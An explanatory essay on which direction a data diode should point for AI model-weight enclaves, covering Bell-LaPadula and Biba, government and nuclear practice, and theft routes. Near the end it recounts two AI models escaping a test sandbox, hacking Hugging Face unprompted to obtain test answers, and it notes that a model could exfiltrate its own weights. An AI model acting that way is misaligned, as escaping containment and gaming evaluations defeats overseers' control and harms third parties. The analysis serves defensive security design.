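# Which Way a One-Way Network Link Should Point: Protecting Secrecy or Integrity in AI Model-Weight Enclaves

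## How a one-way link works and what it protects

A one-way link, or data diode, is a network connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Nuclear power stations install these links pointing outward, so that readings from the plant reach the company's office network but nothing from that network, or from the internet behind it, reaches the plant. Military and intelligence agencies install the same device pointing inward, so that mail and software updates reach a secret network but nothing on it gets out. AI developers now have to choose a direction for links to the machines that hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They face both thieves who would want to copy the weights out and saboteurs who would want to get something in.

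A one-way link's orientation is inward if it lets data only enter the system it protects, and outward if it lets data only leave. The hardware and two rules that researchers wrote down in the 1970s explain why reversing the same device changes what it protects.

### A light source, a detector and some tape

An ordinary fibre-optic connection usually has two strands of glass, with a light source for sending and a light detector for receiving at each end. One strand carries light from the first computer's source to the second computer's detector, and the other carries light back. Removing the second strand leaves one source connected to one detector. A detector does not emit light, so no program on the receiving computer, even a hostile one, can send anything back along the fibre.

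A firewall can also be set to allow traffic one way, but it enforces that setting in software. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software can take over the firewall and rewrite its rules. Security engineers therefore do not count a firewall as a data diode, and some organisations buy the hardware version instead, even though commercial products can cost more than $100,000.

A diode can cost much less than that. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a working one from parts that cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. The parts included two media converters, small boxes that turn the electrical signal of an ordinary network cable into light and back, each with a transmit port and a receive port. They also included a fibre-optic splitter, which divides one beam of light into two.

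The sender's transmit port feeds the splitter. One of the splitter's two outputs goes to the receiver's receive port and forms the one-way link. The other loops back to the sender's own receive port. The diode does not work without this loop, because the two ends negotiate a common speed and mode before the equipment carries any data, and a converter that detects no incoming light never completes the negotiation. The loop gives the sender its own light to detect. Finally, Story and den Besten covered the receiver's transmit port with electrical tape. No fibre runs from that port, so the tape mainly keeps somebody from plugging one in later.

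The guarantee covers only this path. In the same experiment, Story and den Besten also joined the two computers with a normal two-way cable, so that the sender could start and stop the receiver automatically, and both machines were connected to the campus network. These connections were sensible for a test of transfer software, but in a real installation either one would have cancelled the protection. A diode protects a system only if every other way in or out, such as a second cable, a wireless card or a USB stick, is closed or carries data only in the same direction.

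### Carrying two-way protocols over a one-way link

Most network software relies on replies from the other end at several levels. The lowest is the speed negotiation that the loop of fibre satisfies, and the next is address lookup. To send to a machine on a local network, a computer broadcasts a request for the hardware address that belongs to that machine's network address, then waits for a reply. A diode blocks the reply, so Story and den Besten typed the receiver's address into the sender's table by hand. Their program, pydiode, can avoid the lookup by sending to a broadcast address, which every machine on the local network accepts.

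The level above that is harder to patch because TCP, the protocol beneath web pages, email and most file transfers, needs a reply to open a connection. The first computer sends a connection request, the second answers, and the first confirms. Without the answer, the connection never opens and no content leaves the sender. Software for diodes therefore uses UDP, a simpler protocol that sends each packet without waiting for a reply. The receiver cannot request a missing packet again, but this is tolerable on a short, clean link. When pydiode sent every piece of data twice, a billion bits crossed the $70 diode in 2.35 seconds on average, and none of 10,000 trials on Linux failed.

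Rewriting every application to use UDP would be impractical, so practical installations put a proxy computer at each end. Each proxy exchanges data in both directions with the machines on its own side, and only the content of those exchanges crosses the link. Story and den Besten give a small example for MQTT, a messaging protocol common among sensors and industrial devices. Devices on a plant network publish their readings to a central server, the broker. A proxy program on the plant side subscribes to everything on that broker, turns each message into a line of text containing its topic and value, and feeds the lines to pydiode. On the office side, a second proxy reads the lines as they arrive and publishes them to a second broker, where office staff and software can subscribe. Both brokers work as usual without any contact with each other.

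The same method works for a database. The sending proxy copies each change across, the receiving proxy keeps a replica, and people on the receiving side query the replica. The method also works for folders of files and software updates. In all these cases the useful content already moves one way, and the two-way messages around it are routine ones that a proxy can handle locally. Proxies don't help when the content itself goes both ways. For example, if an office engineer wants a reading that the plant never published, the request can't reach the plant.

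### What each side gains

The sending side can receive nothing through the link, so whoever controls the receiving network cannot deliver malicious code, false commands or corrupted files through it. This protects the sending side's integrity, the property that data and systems are not changed or controlled by unauthorized parties. It does not protect the sending side's secrecy, because a hostile program there can send everything it finds through the link.

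The receiving side of the link cannot send anything back. This protects its confidentiality, meaning that protected information does not reach people who are not cleared for it, even after a successful attack. If a poisoned document crosses the link and the attacker's code takes over every computer on the receiving network, that code can delete files, alter them or shut the network down, but it has no channel for sending out what it has read. The link does not protect the receiving side's integrity, because a poisoned document crosses as easily as a clean one.

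The power station and the secret network use the same device in opposite directions. The station only sends data through it, because its temperature and pressure readings are hardly worth stealing, while a false command to a pump could be a disaster. The secret network only receives data, because its owners fear disclosure most, although a virus there would also be a serious nuisance.

### The rule for secrecy

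The theory behind the inward link comes from work at MITRE, a research organisation, for the United States Air Force, which wanted one computer to serve users with different security clearances at the same time. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled such a machine as a set of subjects (running programs that act for users) and a set of objects, such as files. Every subject has a clearance and every object has a classification. The machine is in a secure state if, for each object that a subject is currently using, the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification and the subject holds every need-to-know category attached to the object. Textbooks shorten this to "no read up". Bell and LaPadula proved by induction that a machine stays secure if it starts in a secure state and grants only accesses that meet this condition.

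The condition leaves a gap, which Bell and LaPadula pointed out near the end of the report. A program with a high clearance can add secret material to a file with a low classification. A user with a low clearance can then open the file and read the secret, because the machine still records the file's classification as low. The next volume in the series closed the gap with a condition on writing called the "star property", or "no write down" for short. The volume after that, *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), explains the reasoning. A program that can read one object and write to another of lower classification might copy from the first into the second. If it does, the recorded level of the second object is wrong and the system has lost control of the secret. The machine must therefore refuse that combination of accesses in advance, even for programs with no bad intent, since Bell was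 concerned about bugs and unexpected side effects as well as malice.

Together the two conditions give a rule about flow. Write C for the secrecy level, and suppose a program *s* reads from *a* and writes to *b*. The reading condition requires C(*a*) ≤ C(*s*), and the writing condition requires C(*s*) ≤ C(*b*). Hence information may flow from *a* to *b* only if

C(*a*) ≤ C(*b*).

Secrets may move only to places that are at least as secret as the place they came from. This rule is usually called Bell-LaPadula.

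An inward link applies this rule to whole networks. Security engineers call the more highly classified of two connected networks the high side and the other the low side. If everything within each network shares one classification level, and the only connection is a diode that points from low to high, then the rule holds whatever the programs on either network do, because the fibre can't carry data from high to low.

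Bell also allowed a program to be exempt from the star property if someone had demonstrated that it would never mix information of different levels in the dangerous way. This exemption matters in practice because most secret networks eventually have to release something. A guard is a device that inspects data crossing between networks and passes only what a policy allows. Whenever it lets data out of the high side, it is in effect relying on this exemption. Its safety then depends on how well someone has checked it, whereas a diode's safety depends on the absence of a light source.

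### The rule for integrity

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, observed in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) that researchers working on secure computers had dealt with who may see information but had said little about who may change it. He counted a system as having integrity if it can be trusted to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. An improper modification that makes the system depart from the code is sabotage.

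Sabotage can be direct or indirect. The report compares the direct kind to attacking a person with a knife and the indirect kind to poisoning their food. In a computer, direct sabotage happens when an intruder overwrites a file. Indirect sabotage happens when a trusted program takes in bad data or a malicious subroutine and then does the damage itself. A rule that governs only writing stops direct sabotage, but stopping the indirect kind also requires restricting what a trusted program may read.

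The report sets out several possible policies. The one now known as the Biba rule is the "strict integrity policy", which the report describes as the dual of the secrecy policy. Each subject and object gets an integrity level I. For an object, the level reflects how much harm its sabotage would do, just as a secrecy level reflects how much harm its disclosure would do. A program *s* may read *a* only if I(*s*) ≤ I(*a*), so it takes in nothing less trustworthy than itself. It may write to *b* only if I(*b*) ≤ I(*s*), so it changes nothing more important than itself. Joining the two, information may flow from *a* to *b* only if

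I(*a*) ≥ I(*b*).

Biba proved that information cannot reach a higher integrity level through any chain of programs and files, because each step can only keep the level the same or lower it. An outward link enforces this between a high-integrity plant network and a low-integrity office network by letting readings pass to the office and blocking anything from coming back.

Secrecy and integrity need separate labels because a system can need much more of one than the other. MITRE's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Thousands of unimportant programs consult it, so it has to be widely readable. Military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency, so almost nobody should be able to alter it. A single label can't express this combination of low secrecy and high integrity. A power station's readings are similar. An intelligence network that collects rumours and foreign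 newspapers is close to the reverse, since it is very secret but full of material that nobody vouches for. In each of these systems one kind of harm clearly outweighs the other, so the owners can decide fairly easily which way the link should point.

The strict policy puts many objects out of a trusted program's reach, as the report acknowledges. Two of Biba's alternatives relax it. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, provided that it checks the data itself. The ring policy is far more convenient but far weaker, because no outside control backs up the program's own checks. Any protected system that has to take in material from strangers ends up close to the ring policy, so its integrity depends on how well it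 screens that material.

### The weight enclave and its traffic

A model's weights are a large collection of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. A developer cannot just lock the weights away, because they must be in the memory of working machines whenever the model runs. The usual proposal is to confine them to a small part of the network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such a part, called a Weight Enclave. The document is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a standard of protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state attackers.

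In the draft, a weight enclave is an isolated subnetwork that holds the protected models and the systems that need direct access to their weights. Thiergart and colleagues list the work that needs such access:

- training
- inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings

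Everything else stays outside the enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network cable may join one enclave directly to another. A larger protected network surrounds the enclaves and is cut off from the internet. Researchers write code there, and AI models run experiments in confined environments. An enclave's boundary therefore separates it from this larger network, which is much safer than the internet but contains code that humans have not fully reviewed.

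A working enclave needs traffic in both directions. Code has to come in, though Thiergart and colleagues would admit only tested, cryptographically signed software and would ban interactive programming inside. Training and evaluation data come in after automated screening in a separate staging area checks them for material designed to corrupt a model. The enclave also receives prompts and other requests to the model, continuously if the model is in use. It sends out the model's answers, the results of training runs and interpretability studies, and logs that outside staff use to check whether the machines are healthy and whether anybody is misusing them. Training data can be vast, while an answer to a prompt may be a few kilobytes of text, far smaller than the weights.

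By the measures of the 1970s, the enclave has a high secrecy level because its purpose is to prevent theft of the weights, and a high integrity level because tampering with the model could sabotage any work that depends on it. Prompts going in satisfy the secrecy rule but break the strict integrity rule, and answers coming out do the reverse. If a single ranking were used for both properties, no information could flow between levels at all, as Ray (2018) notes in a set of lecture slides. The power station can operate without inbound messages, and the secret network can mostly operate without outbound ones, but an enclave that serves a model needs both directions because it must receive prompts and send out answers.

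## The case for letting data in and nothing out

An enclave with a strict inward link can't send any messages out over it. Governments have accepted that limit on some links into their secret networks since the 1990s. In return, a spy who breaks into the network through the link can't use it to send data out.

### From an Australian laboratory to NATO's catalogue

The computer scientist Fred Cohen wrote about "digital diodes" in a 1988 journal article. Australia's defence research agency, then called DSTO, built an optical version and published a report on it in July 1995. Stevens's *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (1999) described a simpler design that used only off-the-shelf equipment.

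Stevens's version carried mail and files from a less classified network to a secret one. One fibre joined two transceivers, devices that can both send and receive light. A third transceiver supplied the incoming signal, for which Story and den Besten later used a loop of fibre.

The sending software numbered every file and message so that a program on the secret side could list what was missing. Somebody then had to tell the low side what to send again. Stevens warned against passing that list back electronically, because it might become a covert channel, a way of sending information through something not meant to carry it. An earlier design from researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, the "data pump", kept a small return channel for acknowledgements. Stevens described the diode as the limiting case of the pump, with a return capacity of zero.

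DSTO had by then put related technology on the market. DST Group's *Starlight*, a history by the same agency under its present name, credits Mark Anderson as the principal inventor, in 1992, of a system that let people on secure computers use insecure networks such as the internet. DSTO licensed the technology in 1996, and one of the resulting product lines was called Data Diode. By October 2002 more than 4,500 devices were in daily use, though that figure seems to cover the whole Starlight family and not only the diodes. The agency lists users in Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand. Curt Nilsen built an optical one-way link for a similar purpose at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* explains that he wanted unclassified arms-control monitoring data to reach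 people on both classified and unclassified systems.

NATO now lists such devices in a public catalogue of approved security products. NATO's entries *Sentyron DataDiode EAL7+ 1/10 Gbps (FDDV3)* and *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE* describe a Dutch and a Danish diode that carry data from a less protected network to a more protected one. National authorities have certified both for material up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. A German gateway approved for NATO SECRET works the same way. NATO's *SINA OneWay H* describes it as a diode with a proxy computer on each side and no reporting back to the sender. Its maker, secunet, says customers use it to send internet research results, security updates, audit logs, forwarded email and mirrored databases.

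National rulebooks also cover these links. *Diodes*, from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, has agencies install diodes "to protect the higher classified system". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) calls for evaluated diodes on one-way gateways between networks, and for a more demanding evaluation where a network is SECRET or TOP SECRET.

However, these rules apply only where an agency has already decided that a gateway should be one-way, and the Australian manual also provides for systems with separate upward and downward paths. British guidance has moved further from relying on a single device. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejects the idea that one appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* adds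 that the agency is phasing out its older patterns for importing and exporting data in favour of designs that cover the whole flow. There is therefore strong precedent for using a diode to bring data in, but much weaker precedent for having no way out, since governments also build export routes for material they want to release.

### An intruder who cannot report back

Theft over an ordinary network involves traffic in both directions. The attacker sends in a poisoned file, somebody opens it, and the code inside contacts the attacker's server. The attacker uses that connection to explore the network, learn which machine holds the weights and how the developer protects them, send new commands, and finally copy the weights out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists this pattern among its main threats, describing an attacker on the low side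 who sends malicious software up so that it can leak data down through the return path.

With an inward link, the poisoned file can still arrive and the code can still run, but the attacker receives nothing back. They don't learn whether anyone opened the file, what kind of machine it landed on or whether the code crashed. They can send more instructions, but they have to write them without seeing the result of the last ones. If the code finds the weights anyway, it can't transmit them. An autonomous AI agent would need much less steering than simple malware, but it would have no return path either.

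Stevens concludes that the secrets on the high side stay there even if the software on both networks is malicious. A defender has to check only that no fibre runs back from the receiver's transmit port and that nobody has replaced the receiver's light detector with a part that can also transmit.

A simple formula shows why this appeals to people who expect to face a foreign intelligence service. For an attacker who comes in over the network,

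P(theft) = P(entry) × P(exit | entry),

where the last term is the chance of getting the weights out once the attacker is in. Patching, passwords and virus scanning mostly reduce P(entry). This is also where a rich attacker has the largest advantage, because it can find or buy flaws that no defender knows about. The NCSC's guidance is for organisations that expect such an attacker, one able to exploit unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. An inward link works on the other term. It removes the network's share of P(exit | entry), leaving people, portable drives and whatever physical leakage the equipment allows, and it does so even if P(entry) is 1. Defenders therefore don't have to estimate how good the attacker is at breaking in, which is just as well, since nobody outside the attacker's own organisation can estimate that reliably.

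NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* (2016) gives the example of a company that wants one monitoring centre to receive pictures from outdoor cameras and readings from sensors deep inside its network. The outdoor cameras are exposed to tampering by anyone with a ladder. If a diode lets data pass only from a camera to the centre, a hijacked camera may still send in something harmful, but nothing it plants there can send data back to the camera. NCC Group, a British security company that sold a diode at the time, calls this use "protecting secrets" and the industrial use "protecting assets".

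*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) applies the argument directly to AI. It describes a terminal that runs its model locally, has no ordinary network connection and receives data only through a one-way channel, such as a satellite broadcast or a data diode. Srinivasan and Vasu sort the terminal's interfaces by where an attacker must be to use them: anywhere on a network, within line of sight, or touching the machine. None can be used from just anywhere on a network. They conclude that a remote attacker has no channel to the terminal, and that network worms and remotely controlled botnets can't establish themselves there.

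This conclusion is sound for outgoing traffic but shakier for incoming traffic. Srinivasan and Vasu put the broadcast receiver outside the remote group because an attacker would need a radio transmitter nearby. But someone could break into the broadcaster's computers from another continent and use the legitimate transmitter. The paper addresses this by assuming that the broadcaster is trustworthy and that the terminal checks a cryptographic signature on all data before processing it. The risks it lists otherwise include attacks on the packet-decoding software and a poisoned update to the model's weights. An attacker who controls the sender can therefore still deliver bad data, but can't receive anything in reply. The block on replies doesn't depend on trusting the broadcaster.

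### Which weight enclaves could work this way

An inward-only link is easiest to justify for a store of weights, such as a backup that a developer keeps in case of fire or sabotage. New files arrive through the link and stay in the store. The developer needs them back only in an emergency, when two trusted employees can walk in and collect a drive.

A training run fed from outside also fits reasonably well. Code and data go in, and the main product is the weights, which the developer wants to keep secret. The link should be fast enough. The Dutch diode in NATO's catalogue comes in a version that carries 10 billion bits per second, so 10 terabytes of training data would cross in a little over two hours at full speed. Supervision is harder, because engineers normally watch a run's error rate and hardware faults from their desks, and with a strict inward link they would have to do so from inside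 the enclave.

The third case is a model whose users are all inside the enclave. This comes closest to government practice, in which an analyst logs on to the secret network, reads material brought in from less classified networks and writes a report that stays on the secret network. A model on that network can read the same material and answer the analyst's questions without anything crossing the boundary.

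The effect of an inward link depends on where it is placed. In the SL5 draft, researchers work on a larger protected network that surrounds the weight enclaves. If the link were at an enclave's own wall, they could send the model questions but never see an answer. At the edge of the larger network, the link would let them use the model freely and still stop an intruder from sending the weights to the internet. But the wider boundary also puts many more people and machines on the same side as the secrets. Any one of them could become a route for getting the secrets out, and the link would not stop the weights from spreading among them.

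### Commercial models on classified networks

Companies have already placed commercial models on government networks of this kind. In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a cloud for US intelligence agencies that has no connection to the internet. According to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024), the company spent 18 months on the system and overhauled a supercomputer in Iowa for it. Only the US government can reach the network, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. At launch the system still had to pass the intelligence agencies' testing and accreditation.

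OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Venado moved to a classified network in 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 was running on it. Scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the supercomputer for national security work, including research on how plutonium ages. Vox reported after a visit to Los Alamos that the machines involved process nuclear weapons testing data.

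Neither Manson nor Los Alamos mentions a one-way link or explains how files and updates reach the model. Manson calls Microsoft's cloud "air-gapped", which means only that the network is isolated. Staff might bring in updates by diode, on disks or through a two-way guard. A classified network can also extend beyond one building. If scientists at Livermore use Venado from their desks in California, its answers leave New Mexico, presumably over other classified lines.

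The purpose of the isolation was also different, since it was meant mainly to protect the customer's secrets. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, worried that a model might learn from intelligence officers' questions and later reveal what it had learned, so Microsoft kept the model static. It can read files but doesn't learn from them. Any protection for the weights was a side benefit, and it may not have helped OpenAI much, because OpenAI was also running GPT-4 and o3 for the public on other machines, where a thief could look for the same weights. The two deployments show that a frontier model can do useful work when all its users are on an isolated network, but they offer little evidence about how a developer should connect its own enclave.

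### Answers that must leave

A public chatbot can't run behind a strict inward link, because its replies have to leave the enclave.

Defenders of the inward link can only make a narrower claim, that a developer should serve the public from one enclave and keep its unreleased models, backups and training runs in others that send nothing out. This would still protect a lot, because a model in training may be worth more to a thief than last year's product. But a model loses this protection when the developer releases it, because copies of its weights must then sit on machines that send out answers. Even before release, smaller amounts of data, such as logs and research results, need to leave the enclave. A developer could move the people who use this data inside, which would cost money and reduce independent scrutiny, or give the data a separate exit, in which case the arrangement would no longer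 be strict.

### Malicious input

Stevens acknowledged that a diode leaves the receiving network open to sabotage, and by 1999 even a Word document could carry a virus. Stevens proposed a filter that blocks everything not addressed to the diode's own software, automatic virus checks and, if the threat justified it, a ban on running any imported code. Stevens conceded that these measures offer less assurance against sabotage than the diode offers for secrecy. New Zealand's GCSB also suggests monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode for sudden changes.

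A weight enclave can't adopt the ban, because training runs on imported code. It can require signatures, as the SL5 draft and Srinivasan and Vasu do. Signatures help considerably with code, because the developer can insist that a known team has reviewed and signed each release. They help less with training data. A signature proves which computer approved a file, but the file may still contain millions of web pages by strangers, some of whom may have written them to corrupt a model.

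The better reply is that a developer that discovers tampering can restore a backup or train again, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. This is persuasive for damage that somebody notices, but less so for poisoned data that leaves no obvious trace. The inward link also makes such damage harder to notice, because it prevents logs from reaching outside reviewers.

### People and portable drives

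With no outbound connection, data can leave only by physical means, such as an employee carrying out a drive, which a diode cannot prevent. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about malicious insiders and notes that both spies and disloyal staff have used removable media to get past air gaps.

The defenders answer that this is still a large improvement. An attacker who could once have worked from an office abroad now needs a person in the building, and that person can be vetted, watched and searched. Weights suit this defence better than most government secrets do. An official can memorise a war plan and write it down at home, but nobody can memorise the billions of numbers in a large model, so a thief has to carry out a device that guards might find. They may still miss it, since a drive that holds several terabytes can fit in a pocket. The defence also works less well for training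 methods, which are often short enough to memorise.

They also point out that an inward link removes a common legitimate reason for plugging in a drive. NCC Group observes that organisations with isolated networks end up moving data on USB sticks and DVDs, which can leak secrets and bring in malware such as Stuxnet. If updates and files arrive through the diode, security staff can disable most USB ports and treat any drive as suspicious.

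But this removes only the reasons for carrying data in. An engineer who needs to show a graph to a colleague outside has no link to send it through, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that users of isolated networks may try to move data across the gap in uncontrolled ways. An enclave with a strict inward link would need an official, supervised procedure for carrying results out, because without one staff would probably devise their own.

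## The case for letting data out and nothing in

A link that only lets data out suits companies that run power stations, waterworks and factories, because a command from outside might wreck a boiler or kill workers nearby, while a thief gains little from knowing the boiler's temperature.

### Machines that obey any command

Security engineers call the computers that run physical machinery operational technology (OT), as distinct from office IT. Offices usually rank confidentiality first. Ahmed (2023) explains in *Role of Data Diodes in the Evolving Landscape of OT Cybersecurity* that plants tend to put availability and integrity ahead of confidentiality, because a physical process has to keep running safely. Plant data is raw and not very confidential, though analysts can use it to predict when a machine will need repair.

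Much of this equipment can't check who sent a command. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) examines the control systems of electricity grids, many of which have run for decades. A control centre sends commands to small substation computers that open and close circuit breakers. In many older systems these computers share one line and don't verify the sender, so a hijacked device can pose as the control centre and order another to open a breaker. In a few experiments the breaker reported that it had opened, but the control centre did nothing because it hadn't ordered the change. The devices lack the computing power to run cryptographic checks, and utilities will need decades to replace them. A diode appeals to operators partly because they can add it without altering anything behind it.

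*Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems* (Scott, 2015) points out that an outward one-way link prevents anyone on the office network from scanning the control network, sending it commands or flooding it with traffic. Flooding is serious in a plant because controllers must finish each operating cycle within a fixed time. Scott knew of no reported case of anyone bypassing a diode to get two-way traffic.

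The operator gives up remote control in exchange. Ahmed considers this tolerable for most critical operations, which need staff on site anyway. If analysts outside spot a fault in the exported readings, they have to contact the people at the plant. Chan and Zhou find that too restrictive for parts of a modern grid, where they prefer two-way traffic with equipment that detects false commands.

Plant operators care who sees their data. *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's NCSC, lists six principles that several governments endorse, and one is to protect OT data because it is valuable. Readings can also help an attacker work out how to disrupt a process. Operators still accept some risk of disclosure because they fear interference much more.

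### Copying a plant's records to the office

The typical installation exports a historian, a database that records a plant's measurements over time. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) breaks the process into five steps:

1. The historian on the control network collects data from the process.
2. A sending computer reads the new records from the historian.
3. The sender pushes them through the diode to a receiving computer.
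4. The receiver writes them into a replica of the historian, either on the business network or in a buffer network between the two.
5. Business applications query the replica.

The sender usually adds redundant data, which lets the receiver detect errors and repair many of them. Billing staff and maintenance planners can query the office's replica freely without adding load to the control network. An attacker who takes over the replica can falsify its data and perhaps mislead the managers who rely on it, but can't change the original data or reach the machines it describes.

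OT Security Notes also places a diode deeper inside the plant, between the safety systems and the ordinary control network. The safety systems can send out their status but receive nothing back, so an intruder who has reached the control network can't switch them off through that connection.

### What regulators require and advise

American nuclear plants are the best-known users of outward links. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the rule that binds them, 10 CFR 73.54, in 2009. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), it requires each plant to protect the digital systems behind its safety, security and emergency functions, and to keep an NRC-approved plan for doing so. The rule does not specify how plants must protect those systems.

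The one-way link comes from the guidance that plants use to write these plans, chiefly the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (Revision 1, 2023). In the 2022 draft of that revision, the NRC describes an acceptable network with five levels of protection, with safety and security systems at Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. NRC staff prefer hardware to enforce this, with a transmitter on the more secure side and a receiver on the less secure side. The nuclear industry's template, NEI 08-09, also puts one-way devices around its highest-risk levels, according to Tripwire's *What Is NEI 08-09*.

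Ahmed writes that RG 5.71 "requires" one-way flow, which is slightly too strong. A plant may use another method that satisfies the rule. But once the NRC has approved a plan that includes one-way flow, the plant must follow it, so the difference is small in practice for many reactors.

The NRC also warned in the draft that a diode alone is not adequate protection. An attacker can get around it through a supplier, a portable drive, a wireless connection or physical access to the plant. Software updates also have to bypass the diode, so the NRC advises plants to check each one for known malware and for tampering in transit.

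The rules are now loosening. In June 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to replace prescriptive security rules, including some on cybersecurity, with performance-based ones. A draft guide issued alongside it, the NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers an alternative licensing route open to newer reactor designs. It mentions diodes only as devices that a plant "may" use to limit a network boundary, and it allows for remotely operated reactors, which a strict outward link would rule out.

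Outside the nuclear industry, one-way links are mostly recommended rather than required. Ahmed notes that SP 800-82, the industrial security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions diodes among its recommendations for network architecture. Scott notes that NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes hardware-enforced one-way flow. The industrial standard ISA/IEC 62443 is stricter at its highest security level, where it calls for physical as well as logical isolation of critical networks. In Ahmed's reading, a diode can meet that requirement but a firewall can't.

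The most recent international advice is the British NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which eight agencies from seven countries issued in January 2026. The agencies want plants to start every connection from the inside, so no outsider can open one, although replies still come back in. Where possible, they want traffic that only goes out. Network settings can enforce this in the simplest cases, and the agencies suggest considering hardware where the threat or risk is high. They also recommend the one-way historian copy. They describe all of these as goals, not minimum requirements.

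So regulators prefer the outward link for systems whose failure could hurt people, provided that other defences surround it. The NCSC and its partners also advise plants to encrypt traffic that crosses their boundary, so that an eavesdropper can't use it to learn how to disrupt the process. But the receiving network has to decrypt the data to use it, so encryption doesn't hide the data from that network.

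### An enclave that nobody can reach

A remote theft from a weight enclave starts when the attacker gets a poisoned file or a hostile request into the network, and an outward link prevents this. If no message can enter, the attacker can't look for weak points, plant a program or tell a program what to copy. In the formula from the previous section, P(theft) = P(entry) × P(exit | entry), an outward link removes the network's share of P(entry), and an inward link removes its share of P(exit | entry). If the attacker has only the network, either link reduces the product to zero, so both work equally well.

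The outward link would then have a large advantage, because it also stops sabotage over the network, which an inward link does not.

An outward link would also let the enclave's logs reach people outside, which a strict inward link prevents. A monitoring centre with an ordinary two-way connection can become a way in, and the NRC draft says plants may have to analyse whether theirs does. A centre that only receives data can't be a network route into the systems it monitors. The NCSC and its partners say that a plant under attack may be able to cut every other connection and keep its diode running, so operators can still see what is happening. An AI developer that suspected a break-in could do the same with its enclave.

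The last advantage of an outbound-only link is that it can protect a master copy while still allowing copies to be published. In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta suggests keeping the authoritative version of sensitive data in a protected zone and sending only approved copies through a diode to the environment where an AI system works. Whatever happens to the copies, nobody can reach the original through the link. Dutta works for OPSWAT, which sells diodes, but this part of the reasoning is sound.

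### Thieves who are already inside

The argument fails because a theft doesn't have to begin with a message from outside. An employee with access to the weights already knows what to copy. A malicious program hidden in a chip, a software library or the enclave's original installation can have built-in instructions, such as to wait until a large file of weights appears and then send it. The outward link gives both a fast connection out of the building. A diode of the kind that carries training data could move a very large model in hours.

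The lack of replies would hardly slow an attacker down. The redundancy that repairs a historian's records would also repair stolen weights, and a program could send the whole file several times. Someone would still have to collect the copy from the receiving network, but that network is less protected than the enclave, and the attacker can target it over ordinary two-way connections.

Routes into an enclave also stay open whichever way the link points. Training needs code and data, and if they can't arrive through the link, staff have to bring them in on drives. The developer would then import large amounts of material by the route the NRC warns about. Careful checks would catch known malware, but an attacker with a state's resources can write new malware.

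The program that needs no orders might be the AI model itself. Dutta recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their network access, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to get the test's answers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. An outward link would have defeated this plan because the answers could not have come back, but it would not have stopped a model from sending out a copy of its own weights.

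The two orientations leave different attacks open:

| How the attack gets in | How the weights get out | Inward link | Outward link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the link | Over the link | Stops it | Stops it |
| Over the link | Somebody carries them out | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Through a person, a drive or tampered equipment | Over the link | Stops it | Does not stop it |
| Through a person, a drive or tampered equipment | Somebody carries them out | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |

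The choice between them therefore depends on whether it is easier to carry an attack in or to carry the weights out. Carrying the attack in looks much easier. A malicious program can be a few kilobytes long and hide in a delivery the enclave needs, and the person who brings it in may not know it is there. The weights of a frontier model are far larger, and someone has to knowingly carry them past the guards. For secrecy, then, the outward link leaves the easier route open.

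Its defenders can reply that a computer on the sending side should check everything and pass only approved types of message. This would help, but the secrecy of the weights would then depend on that computer, which is a guard, and not on the diode. A program that controls the machines writing the logs can also hide stolen data in messages that look normal.

Plant operators can accept this weakness. Ahmed acknowledges that an outward diode cannot protect the confidentiality of a plant's data, but says that the data isn't very confidential and that the business network receiving it should have decent protection of its own. Model weights, however, are the most valuable thing the developer has, and the network receiving data from the enclave is by design less secure than the enclave.

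### Questions that cannot get in

A chatbot fails behind an outward link because it could send answers but never receive users' prompts, which is the reverse of the problem with an inward link.

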